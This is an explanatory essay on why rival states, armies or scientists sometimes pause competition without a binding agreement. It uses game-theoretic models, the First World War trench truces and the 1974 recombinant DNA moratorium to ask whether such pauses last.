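# When rival states or firms pause competition of their own accord, and whether such pauses last

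## What is a spontaneous pause between rivals, and why is it hard to keep?

Rivals sometimes stop competing even though no court, treaty or government makes them. In 1915 British gunners on the Western Front mostly did not shell the roads that carried food to the German trenches, because the Germans could have shelled the British supply roads in return. In 1974 molecular biologists put off several kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) after a group of their colleagues asked them to. From late 1958 until September 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons, though no treaty forbade it.

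A pause is a period in which rivals hold back from something they could do and would gain from. It is spontaneous when the rivals, or people in their own ranks, begin it without a binding treaty, law or court order requiring it. The gain is essential to the definition, because a country with no wish to test a weapon is not pausing when it doesn't test one. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses "Harmony" for situations in which nobody would gain by cheating, and advises analysts who see cooperation to suspect Harmony before crediting anyone with resisting temptation. Some celebrated acts of restraint probably involved less temptation than they seem to.

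Spontaneous pauses come in three forms. In a tacit truce, neither side states the pause, and each keeps it as long as the other does. One example is the quiet ration roads in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) describes similar behavior among firms, which keep prices high without communicating because each expects a price war if it undercuts the rest. In parallel restraint, each rival announces its own halt and says that it depends on the others, as the nuclear powers did in 1958. A moratorium is a publicly declared pause, usually with a stated scope and sometimes an end date, like the biologists' pause of 1974. These forms overlap. Newspapers also called the nuclear halt a moratorium, and a tacit truce becomes parallel restraint as soon as both sides admit to it.

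A spontaneous pause differs from a treaty or a law in its origin. Young (1982), in *Regime dynamics*, sorts international regimes by origin into spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. On that scheme, a treaty is a negotiated order and a law is an imposed one, with somebody able to punish those who break it. A pause also differs from a surrender, which ends the rivalry because the loser gives up the means to continue. In a pause, every rival keeps the means to resume, and the others know it.

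At least between states, a pause differs less from a treaty than it seems to. As Oye points out, no authority above governments can guarantee that they will keep their promises, signed or unsigned. Most of the reasoning about pauses therefore applies to treaties too, although a treaty can add a great deal, such as an agreed definition of a breach, a right to inspect and a procedure for leaving.

People who ask whether a pause lasted may want to know how long the restraint held before somebody broke it or everybody dropped it, or whether a binding rule replaced it before it broke. A ten-year halt that ends in a burst of new testing, with no treaty to replace it, lasts far longer than an eight-month halt that ends on the day a treaty enters into force. But for anyone who wants a pause to lead to a treaty, the shorter halt is the better result, because the treaty takes over and nobody goes back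 to the old competition.

### Temptation and mistrust

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of why restraint is difficult. In both, two rivals decide separately whether to hold back or to defect, which means doing what the pause rules out, openly or in secret. The better-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Axelrod uses, it looks like this:

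| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect alone, 5), R (the reward for mutual restraint, 3), P (the punishment when both defect, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff for holding back alone, 0). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma.

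The other model is the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. Staying at the post corresponds to holding back. The encyclopedia's typical payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

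Here R is larger than T, so neither side gains by defecting while the other holds back. But each side may doubt that the other will hold back. If A expects B to defect, A should defect too, because that earns 3 instead of 0. Defecting earns A 3 whatever B does, while holding back earns, on average, 4 multiplied by the probability that B also holds back. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks that probability is above three in four, and at even odds it should defect.

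Larger groups make this much worse when a single defector can spoil the result. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that any given rival's nine competitors all hold back is only about 39 per cent.

Whether reassurance is enough to sustain a pause depends on which of the two games the rivals are in. In a stag hunt it is enough, because inspectors, open laboratories or a credible public promise can move everyone to restraint, and nobody then has a reason to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma reassurance alone achieves nothing, because a rival who is certain that the other is holding back can gain 2 by defecting. Defectors must also face consequences afterwards.

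The two games differ most clearly when one side stops first. In a stag hunt, a rival can stop, let the other see it, and expect the other to follow, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the other side will keep competing and take the payoff of 5. The encyclopedia traces this reasoning to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other because neither expects any return, and both lose their harvest. The two games can look alike from outside, since both can end with everyone competing, and in either game a rival can easily say "we would stop if they did."

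Rivals can sometimes make cooperation easier by changing the payoffs. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when exploiting others brings little gain, being exploited does little harm, mutual restraint brings large gains, and each side expects the other to cooperate. In an example that Oye draws from Jervis, a state that buys defensive rather than offensive weapons reduces both its own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. Enough such changes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

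Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that both games are usually inadequate as accounts of international conflict. Oye takes the warning seriously and adds the case of Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers open competition to mutual restraint, so neither trust nor punishment will produce a pause. A pause can also suit the people who would have to keep it but have no value to those who give them orders. Axelrod observes that in the trenches, restraint suited the battalions on both sides, while their high commands were fighting something close to a zero-sum war, in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

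### Meeting again

Rivals who play the prisoner's dilemma only once have no reason to pause. Most rivals expect to meet again, though. In the repeated game, each can make its next move depend on what the other has done so far, so it can threaten to resume competing if the other does.

The most famous way of doing so is tit for tat, which means holding back in the first round and then copying the other side's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to send in computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. He then ran a second tournament with 63 entries from people who all knew the results of the first, and tit for tat won again. Axelrod said it won because it never defects first, answers a defection at once, forgives afterward, and is easy for the other side to understand.

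When other researchers ran new tournaments in 2004 and 2005, tit for tat came only fourteenth out of fifty in the one most like Axelrod's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. How well a strategy does depends on which others it meets. The more general point still holds that rivals can sustain restraint without trust, friendship, spoken promises or a common authority, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other and each will answer a defection. Axelrod thought that even arms control between the superpowers could develop tacitly in this way.

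Rivals can keep a pause going only if they care enough about the future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. δ can also be the probability that there will be a next round, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

Now suppose that each side holds back until the other defects and then defects for ever. A rival that keeps the pause earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A rival that breaks it earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the pause is at least as good when

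3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

In general, the discount factor δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The top of the fraction is what a defector gains in the round of the breach. The bottom is that gain plus what the defector loses in each later round. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses the same numbers for two building firms that can bid high or undercut each other. A firm that keeps its price up averages 3 a round, while one that undercuts averages 4 if δ is 0.25 but only 2 if δ is 0.75.

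Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat available in this game, because a rival can always secure 1 by defecting. No threat can therefore keep both sides holding back in every round if δ is below 0.5. Gentler threats need more patience. Against tit for tat, a rival can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to restraint. The rival gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so tit for tat deters this only if δ is at least two thirds. Forgiveness does, however, spare the two sides an endless feud over one mistake.

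Above the threshold a pause could last, but someone still has to start it. Mutual defection in every round is also stable, at any discount factor, because a rival that holds back alone gains nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to explain how an industry settles on one stable pattern rather than another.

### Slow detection and large prizes

The calculation so far assumes that the injured side notices a breach immediately and answers in the next round. If cheating instead stays hidden for k rounds, the defector collects 5 in each of them before punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With k = 3, the discount factor must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same figure for two firms that can change their prices only every three periods, since a delay in responding has the same effect as a delay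 in noticing.

A larger prize raises the bar even when detection is quick. If defecting alone brings 21 instead of 5, the threshold is (21 − 3)/(21 − 1), or 0.9. Delay and a large prize compound each other:

| Rounds before rivals respond | Discount factor needed if T = 5 | Discount factor needed if T = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (2 expected rounds) | 0.90 (10 expected rounds) |
| 3 | 0.79 (about 5) | 0.97 (about 29) |
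| 12 | 0.94 (about 18) | 0.99 (about 114) |

In the figures in brackets, δ is the chance of another round. With the small prize and a quick response, rivals can keep a pause going even if they expect to meet only twice. With the large prize and a lag of twelve rounds, they need to expect more than a hundred meetings. The prize of 21 in the right-hand column breaks a rule many theorists impose, that R must be at least the average of T and S. Two rivals who took turns to defect would average 10.5 a round, compared with 3 from restraint. The threshold is still correct for a pause, but rivals who could trust each other to alternate would prefer that to holding back.

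Some prizes make a pause even harder to keep because winning them changes later rounds. Oye gives the example of a surprise attack when attackers have the advantage. The victim may be unable to hit back, so the situation resembles a game played once, however long the two states coexist. The formula gives the same result. If a successful defector can expect 3 a round afterwards instead of 1, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1, and no rival that discounts the future at all will keep the pause.

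New technology can end a pause even if no one defects, and that prospect makes the pause harder to keep. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms sharing a market where, in each period, an innovation could wipe out one or both of them. Without innovation, the firms can keep cooperating if their discount factor, the weight they give next period's profits relative to this period's, is at least 0.5. A 20 per cent chance of such an innovation raises that threshold to 0.625, and at 50 per cent no discount factor below 1 is enough. A pause is also harder to keep with more rivals, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by defecting. In the same model without innovation, the threshold rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.67 for three.

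Even when rivals can observe each other quickly, they may disagree about what counts as a defection, as Washington and Moscow did over détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. They may also see a bad result without knowing its cause. A firm that suddenly sells nothing may have lost its customers to a rival that cheated or to a slump in demand. Always forgiving the loss would invite cheating, but retaliating for ever would end the pause at the first slump. Ivaldi and colleagues set out a version of this problem in which the firms do best by fighting a price war after every collapse in sales, just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, even though some of those collapses will be slumps in which nobody cheated.

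A government will also struggle to play tit for tat if domestic politics keeps it from restarting a weapons programme or from stopping it again afterwards. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners resist the cancellation of a weapon even when it answers a rival's restraint, and that governments may find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the rival's behaviour.

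### A known last round

An end date creates a different problem. Suppose both sides know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens, restraint in round nine gains them nothing, and they defect then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so the pause never begins. Game theorists call this backward induction. It applies even when the exact end date is uncertain, as long as both sides know the latest possible round.

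The argument that a known end date makes a pause impossible depends on each side being certain that the other is perfectly rational, and staying certain even after nine rounds in which the other has behaved differently. If one side has even a small suspicion that the other might be playing tit for tat, it can be worth holding back until near the end. In experiments with long games of fixed length, people mostly do hold back until the last few rounds. So a known end date is more likely to disrupt the last part of a pause than the whole of it.

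Oye doubts that the last-round problem often arises between states, because they rarely know when their last dealing will be. A declared moratorium with an end date is closer to the textbook case, but that date is a last round only if the rivals expect nothing to follow it. If they expect to renew the pause, or to replace it with a treaty that a breach would put at risk, they still have something to lose by breaking it. A leader in a final term can face a last round even when the country does not, and so has less reason to care about what comes later.

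Nobody can measure a government's discount factor or put a figure on the sucker's payoff in a trench, so the thresholds are no use for predicting the month in which a pause will fail. Their use is in showing which facts about a pause to look for:

- Did the same rivals expect to keep meeting, and did the people making the decisions care about the later meetings?
- How long did a breach take to come to light, and could the others tell it from an accident or a misunderstanding?
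- Could the injured side hit back, at a cost it would accept, and did its rivals believe that it would?
- How much was there to gain by breaking the pause first, and would winning have put the defector beyond retaliation?
- Did everyone know when the pause would end, and what did they expect to come after it?

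## Why did soldiers in the First World War stop shooting, and what ended it?

Soldiers on the Western Front held their fire in two different ways. At Christmas 1914, large numbers of them climbed out of their trenches and met the enemy in the open, and in many places this ended within days. In quiet sectors, for much of the war, opposing units also fired less than they could have, or fired to miss, usually without speaking to each other. This second practice, usually called "live and let live", is the better test of whether rivals can keep a pause going, because no holiday prompted it and the high commands of all the main armies opposed it.

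### Christmas 1914

The British held only about 20 miles of the front that winter, in Flanders and just to the south. The historian Simon Jones, in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*, writes that troops fraternised along two-thirds of it. But Baker, in *Legends, myths and realities*, went through the British records unit by unit and found that the truce was patchy even in the centre of the line, where it was most common, and that the corps at the two ends barely took part. Some French and German troops also met, but more rarely.

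Nobody counted the men involved. Yvonne Chiu's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, gives the popular figure of 100,000 British and German soldiers. History's *The Christmas Truce of 1914* describes that number as an upper claim and the real one as unknowable. Local reports are more definite. One British brigadier told his superiors that about 200 of his men and even more Germans had met between the lines on Christmas Day. Many others never left their trenches. Baker shows that in many places the two sides agreed to let each other bury the dead and had little or no other contact.

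The men had practical reasons to stop as well as sentimental ones. Failed attacks in the week before Christmas had left bodies all over no man's land, the ground between the trenches, and in many areas the men used the truce mainly to bury them. Both sides also repaired flooded trenches in daylight, and officers noted where the enemy kept his machine guns. Some units refused to take part. The 2nd Grenadier Guards, who had lost heavily on Christmas Eve, shot at Germans who put their heads up to shout greetings. Few of those who did join in thought they were ending the war. Jones judges that most soldiers on both sides believed in their cause and expected to go back to fighting for it.

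In one sector, opposing officers exchanged signals before the war restarted. At half past eight on Boxing Day morning, Captain Stockwell of the Royal Welch Fusiliers, quoted in The Gazette's *World War 1*, fired three shots into the air. A German captain appeared on the opposite parapet, the two men bowed and saluted, and the German fired two shots in return. Other sectors stayed quiet for longer. One British general allowed an informal armistice on 26 and 27 December to bury the dead and clear ditches, and on the 28th a brigade commander told his battalions to use the continuing calm to strengthen their defences. Floods then stopped the meetings, but a general lack of hostility lasted for many weeks.

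General Smith-Dorrien, who commanded the British II Corps, had banned unofficial armistices on 5 December 1914, before the Christmas truce. After Christmas he angrily demanded the names of the officers and units responsible. On 29 December the German army forbade fraternisation as high treason, and three days later Smith-Dorrien ordered courts martial for any officer or NCO who allowed it. But Jones finds no British soldier punished for the 1914 truce except two officers who lost their leave.

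The ban largely worked. Small truces recurred as late as 1917, but never on the scale of Christmas 1914. In the months after that Christmas, a few units still made arrangements by shouting or signalling. In one sector both sides kept the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and flags marked places that snipers would leave alone. Soldiers who met openly were easy to catch, and Axelrod reports that spoken agreements became rare after commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions.

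### Live and let live

Most of what is known about the quieter truces comes from *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. He drew on diaries, letters and reminiscences from virtually all of the 57 British divisions, with an average of more than three sources for each, and relied less on French and German sources. A couple of hundred accounts, or not many more, are enough to describe in detail how truces worked, but they are much weaker evidence of how common truces were.

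Ashworth estimated how common truces were, using regimental and other archives. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) reports his conclusion that truces existed about a quarter of the time. *Christmas Truce*, from the activist site Network23, attributes a higher figure to the same book by Ashworth, between a third and a half of the line where British faced German troops. The first figure is safer to use because Northcott and Alexandrova give page numbers for it. On either figure, most of the front was not under truce at any given moment.

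Soldiers had opportunities to stop shooting. They spent about 90 per cent of their time in combat in small engagements rather than great battles, according to Pan Macmillan's description of *Trench Warfare 1914-18*. In the small engagements they had some choice about how hard to fight.

Many truces began by accident, when each side stopped firing for its own reasons and then noticed that the other had stopped too. In November 1914 both sides brought up rations after dark at about the same hour, and neither fired while its own men were out fetching food. Within a couple of nights the British ration parties were laughing and talking on the way back. Heavy rain also stopped the shooting, because it made attacks almost impossible, and sometimes the shooting did not start again when the weather improved. Restraint could then spread from one hour of the day to several, or from one weapon to another,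 and neighbouring units copied what they saw.

Headquarters still expected firing, so the men fired, but in ways the enemy could predict. After a day or two in the line, one British colonel knew to the minute when and where the next German shell would land, and walked about accordingly. In another sector, the Germans set their watches by a British gun that fired at the same spot at seven every evening, and a few of them crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Patrols took routes where they would not meet anyone, or pretended not to see each other. According to EHNE, a European history encyclopedia, enemies sometimes told each other their habits to keep losses down.

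Soldiers who held their fire took care to show the enemy that they were still armed and dangerous. German snipers would pick a spot on a cottage wall and fire at it until they had cut a hole. Artillery crews placed a few very accurate shots where they would do no harm. The British could see from this that the Germans were holding back by choice, and how much harm they could do if they stopped holding back.

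When one side broke the local rules, the other often retaliated two or three times as heavily. A British officer wrote that his men rarely used their rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. If both sides had always done this, one grenade would have brought three, then nine, then twenty-seven. Axelrod thinks that exchanges usually died out because the side that started them accepted the heavier reply, and because many shots missed. This retaliation was harsher than tit for tat, and it depended on the offender choosing to stop.

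Some soldiers came to feel that they owed the enemy something. A British officer described men from both armies standing on their parapets when a salvo of German shells arrived. Everyone took cover, and nobody was hurt. Then one of the Germans, who were Saxons, climbed back up and called across that they were very sorry, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod takes the apology as a sign that long cooperation had changed what the men wanted, as well as what they thought prudent.

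A battalion, about a thousand men, changed places with another roughly every eight days. *A Game for Christmas* describes a British routine of three to seven days in the firing line, the same time in the support trenches, the same again in reserve, and about a week in billets. A battalion on that routine spent a quarter of its time or less in the firing line. An understanding known only to one battalion would have ended within about a week, so the outgoing men explained the local customs to their replacements. A battalion could have fired freely on its last night and left the newcomers to face the enemy's reply, but it had reason not to, because it was usually moving only a short way back and could expect to return.

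Artillery threatened these truces because gunners sat well behind the front trenches, where the enemy could not easily hit them, and so had less to lose from a fight than the infantry did. The infantry tried to win them over by giving food to the artillery's forward observers and greeting new ones with the hope that they were not going to start trouble. Ashworth also describes how, when enemy guns shelled their trench, the infantry got their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who could then press the enemy's gunners to stop. Northcott and Alexandrova report that this worked better than firing at the guns themselves.

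### Raids that headquarters could count

The generals could see whether a battalion had joined a major attack, but between the big battles they could not tell who was shooting to kill. They relied on reports of patrols and ammunition fired, which the men learned to supply. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

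Raids were much harder to fake. A raid was a planned attack on the enemy's trench by ten to two hundred men, who were ordered to kill or capture whoever was there. The raiders brought back prisoners if they succeeded, and their own casualties showed that they had tried if they failed. A soldier's short story, which Ashworth retells as fiction, imagines a way round this. British soldiers ordered to raid go across to the Germans with a stray dog and some money, hoping that somebody will volunteer to be captured. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse, on condition that it gets a decent burial, and headquarters is satisfied.

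After a raid, the raiders knew that a reply was coming but not when or where, and the men they had attacked could not tell whether the raid was the first of a series. Headquarters also decided how large the reply would be, so the battalion that had raided could no longer calm things down by accepting retaliation without answering it. Soldiers who had lost friends wanted revenge. In Ashworth's summary, raiding replaced an expectation of trust with one of mistrust, and nobody could turn a raid into a harmless ritual.

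According to Axelrod, the British high command introduced raids to show its French allies that it was doing its share of the fighting. It also believed that raids would restore its men's offensive spirit and kill more enemy soldiers than the British would lose. Ending the truces was not its aim. Chiu describes raids more directly as a response to inactivity in the trenches. The two accounts are similar, since generals who wanted to restore an offensive spirit had presumably noticed that it was lacking. But the generals seem not to have understood why the front was quiet. Many of their soldiers did, and Ashworth found them ruefully predicting, before the policy began, that raids would make truces impossible.

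Besides raids, mining under the enemy's trenches broke truces, because no garrison would stay peaceful with explosives beneath it. Ashworth also gives most of a chapter to quarrels between front-line troops and other parts of the same army. Raiding can explain only how existing truces ended, not why about three-quarters of the front had none.

### Was shooting ever worth it?

Axelrod treats each pair of opposing battalions as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Battalions fit this model because each was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for fire from its stretch of trench, and small enough to control its own men. But the situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if shooting brings a short-term advantage, even against an enemy who is holding back. Axelrod argues briefly that it does, because headquarters might order a major battle in the sector at any time, and a battalion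 that had already weakened the one opposite would have a better chance of surviving it.

Axelrod's reading caught on quickly. The philosopher Ian Hacking adopted it in a 1984 review for The New York Review of Books, and textbooks still use it. But doubts soon followed. *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (Gowa, 1986) quotes Ashworth's statement that "aggression and survival were inversely related" against Axelrod. By that account, a soldier who wanted to live had every reason to keep things quiet.

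The statistician Andrew Gelman independently reached the same view and put it more bluntly. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated or otherwise, and that they held their fire because it reduced their immediate risk. A man who shoots shows the enemy where he is. In the lecture slides *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), Gelman says that this danger exists whether or not the other side is shooting. If so, the trenches were a case of Oye's Harmony, and the restraint needs no special explanation. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) accordingly concludes that the fighting is what needs explaining. Gelman's answer is that commanders manipulated the situation to make the soldiers fight. In a post for Good Authority, Gelman admits that he has no special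 knowledge of the war and relies on Ashworth's book, as Axelrod did, so the dispute is about how to interpret Ashworth's evidence.

A reader of Gelman's blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, objected that he had ignored repetition. The reader wrote that in a single encounter a soldier would do best to shoot and go home to a reward, and that restraint made sense only because he expected to face the same enemy for months. The reply on the blog was that even in a single encounter no individual has a reason to risk his life by shooting. That is a fair answer, because if soldiers are not tempted to shoot in any one encounter, repeating the encounter does not create the temptation.

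This does not quite answer Axelrod, who argues that soldiers were tempted to shoot because weakening the enemy would help them in a later battle. But weakening the enemy helped the army a great deal, the battalion somewhat and the individual private very little. If a private killed a German sniper tonight, everyone in his battalion might be slightly safer next month, but he alone would run the risk of firing. By next month, another battalion might be holding the trench. For most infantrymen on most days, Gelman and Gowa seem to be right.

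Their account does not explain why soldiers threatened each other, which they would not have needed to do if firing were simply foolish. Snipers shot holes in walls as a warning, and battalions made it a rule to return three grenades for every one thrown at them. Breaches were also common, even before raiding spread, so some people on each side were clearly inclined to shoot.

Ashworth's evidence, as Northcott and Alexandrova present it, helps to show which soldiers still wanted to shoot. Some were gunners, who were relatively safe, and others were hotheads whom their comrades could not always control. The most important group was the elite units, which had different attitudes and incentives; truces occurred overwhelmingly between units that were not elite. The threat of retaliation did matter, but perhaps more because it frightened the other men in the trench than because it deterred the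 man who wanted to shoot. They would also come under fire, so they had good reason to stop him.

Northcott and Alexandrova argue more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma explains very little here even if the payoffs are right. Two sides that both play tit for tat should never breach a truce, yet these soldiers often did and needed ways to restore calm afterwards. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, similarly objects that the usual model does not predict occasional attacks and well-contained retaliation. The model also does not explain the rituals and the sense of obligation, as Axelrod concedes, or why most sectors had no truce. Northcott and Alexandrova add that the soldiers understood reciprocity without any theory.

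Much of this counts against tit for tat in particular, but not against the more general idea that men held back partly because the enemy would retaliate. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that idea and think it so obvious that Ashworth and the soldiers hardly bothered to state it. But they deny that calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma adds anything to Ashworth's history.

Axelrod and Gelman differ on what kept truces going. In Axelrod's account, truces lasted because the same units faced each other for long periods and each controlled its own response. Moving units without a handover, or letting someone else decide on retaliation, should then have been enough to break them. In Gelman's account, truces lasted because the men in the trenches wanted to live and their commanders could not see what they were doing, while long acquaintance with the enemy helped but was not necessary. Raids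 do not show which account is right, because they both took control of the response away from the battalions and let headquarters see who was fighting.

Elite units mostly went on fighting, although they sat in the same sort of trenches, opposite the same enemy, and had as much to fear from a bullet. Repeated contact and the wish to survive were not enough to stop the shooting where a unit's members wanted to fight or felt that they had to. Live and let live seems to have needed men on both sides who already preferred quiet, a credible threat of retaliation to restrain those who did not, and superiors who could not tell what was going on. Once headquarters found evidence of fighting that it could count, the men's preferences made little difference.

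### Truces in other wars

Truces like live and let live also developed outside trench warfare, although Chiu calls them its product and says they did not develop in other circumstances. In the winter of 1862–63, during the American Civil War, the Union and Confederate armies faced each other across the Rappahannock River at Fredericksburg, Virginia. Their pickets, the sentries posted in front of each army, often agreed not to fire at one another. They talked across the water and swapped Northern coffee for Southern tobacco, sending some of the goods over on small homemade boats. Officers forbade the trade but failed to stop it. In the spring the armies moved, and they fought each other again at Chancellorsville.

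The Rappahannock was much like a quiet sector in Flanders, except that it had no continuous trench line. The two sides stayed within earshot of each other for months, and shooting a sentry would not have affected the campaign. Jones notes that unauthorised fraternisation could also break out in sieges, where opposing forces were close together for a long time. Such truces are rare in wars of movement, where soldiers seldom meet the same enemy twice.

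Close supervision could prevent truces even on a static front. According to Lafon (2015) in *Christmas Truce*, soldiers tried to limit the violence on all fronts of the First World War, but anger at the enemy and the norms of military life, among other things, held them back. So did the high degree of supervision in some armies, such as the Italian.

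## Did the recombinant DNA moratorium hold, and how have later scientific pauses fared?

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists paused part of their research. Unlike the soldiers in quiet sectors, who hid their restraint from their commanders, the biologists announced their pause in *Science* and *Nature* and asked everyone who could do the same experiments to join them. As far as anyone knows, everyone did, until an international conference agreed on safety rules seven months later. Biologists have tried several times since then to repeat that success, with mixed results.

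### What the biologists put off

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to chop up foreign DNA. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how researchers at Stanford found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky ends", which readily join to other DNA cut in the same way. A researcher could use it to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small, free-floating piece of DNA in a bacterium, and the bacterium would then copy the gene along with the plasmid. By mid-1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Stanley Cohen of Stanford and a colleague had copied frog DNA in this way.

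Recombinant DNA researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Most believed that their strain, K-12, could not survive outside the laboratory, but a K-12 cell might pass its plasmids to a hardier strain before it died. Nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying a toxin gene, resistance to an antibiotic or part of a tumour virus began to spread. Many people entering the field were biochemists who had never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves.

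Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up one such experiment. He and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan in a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, who worked there, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg was annoyed, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), but he consulted other colleagues and put the experiment on hold. That summer he also lectured on his research at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people discussed the hazards of genetic engineering over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

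Berg's decision did not bind anyone else, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the scientists asking for plasmids two years later were planning the same sort of tumour-virus experiment. In June 1973, after Boyer described his enzyme at a conference, another participant remarked, "now we can put together any DNAs we want to." Attendees asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

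The committee met for a single day in April 1974. Two members, David Baltimore and Richard Roblin, were ready to urge a broad moratorium, while some of the others felt that even suggesting one infringed scientists' right to choose their own experiments. The committee had almost no precedent. The closest was a 1940 agreement among physicists outside Germany, Italy and Japan to stop publishing results in nuclear physics, and that had not stopped anyone from doing the experiments.

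In their letter of 26 July 1974, Berg and his colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- putting genes for antibiotic resistance or for bacterial toxins into bacteria that did not already have them
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The committee disagreed about experiments that joined animal DNA to plasmids, because so much planned research involved them. It asked only that researchers not undertake them lightly. It urged caution because, according to the letter quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, many kinds of animal DNA contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.

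The signers did not ask for a halt to other research, such as work on plasmids that carry drug resistance naturally. *Nature* accidentally dropped some words from its version, which made the signers seem to want that work stopped too, and some British plasmid researchers objected sharply. The pause had no fixed end date, but Berg and his colleagues also asked for an international conference on the hazards, and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to draw up guidelines. Everyone could therefore expect a decision soon.

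### Why nobody is known to have broken the pause

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", and Grace agrees. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, writes only that no violations are known, which is the safer conclusion because nobody inspected laboratories. Still, a scientist gains little from an experiment without publishing it, and a paper on one of the deferred experiments would have raised questions about when the work was done. Someone who secretly began the work during the pause and published afterward would have been much harder to detect.

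In Britain the pause was only partly voluntary. In March 1973 smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people, and the public was worried. The Medical Research Council, which funded much of British biology, essentially banned the experiments that Berg's group had listed. In the United States, a company sent out one order of restriction enzymes with a printed notice that it had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments.

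Researchers gave up little by keeping the pause. Grace reports that the signers limited the list of paused experiments partly to make it more likely that others would accept it, and researchers had plenty of other experiments to do. The wait was also short, so a laboratory that broke the pause while others kept it would have gained a lead of several months. A laboratory that waited didn't fall behind as long as its competitors waited too, and no company yet had a product that depended on the results.

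Some of the researchers best placed to take that lead had signed the letter, including Boyer and Cohen, whose methods had made the experiments easy. The field was small enough that many of its leaders knew each other. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now because the field is larger, more competitive and under more commercial pressure. NIH also funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects. It did not enforce the pause, but anyone caught breaking it would soon have had to ask NIH for more money.

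Researchers also had a selfish reason to wait, because if an experiment produced a dangerous organism, the people in the laboratory would be exposed first. To that extent the case resembles Oye's Harmony, in which nobody would gain by cheating. But according to Grace, Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained the danger away if his own work had been at stake.

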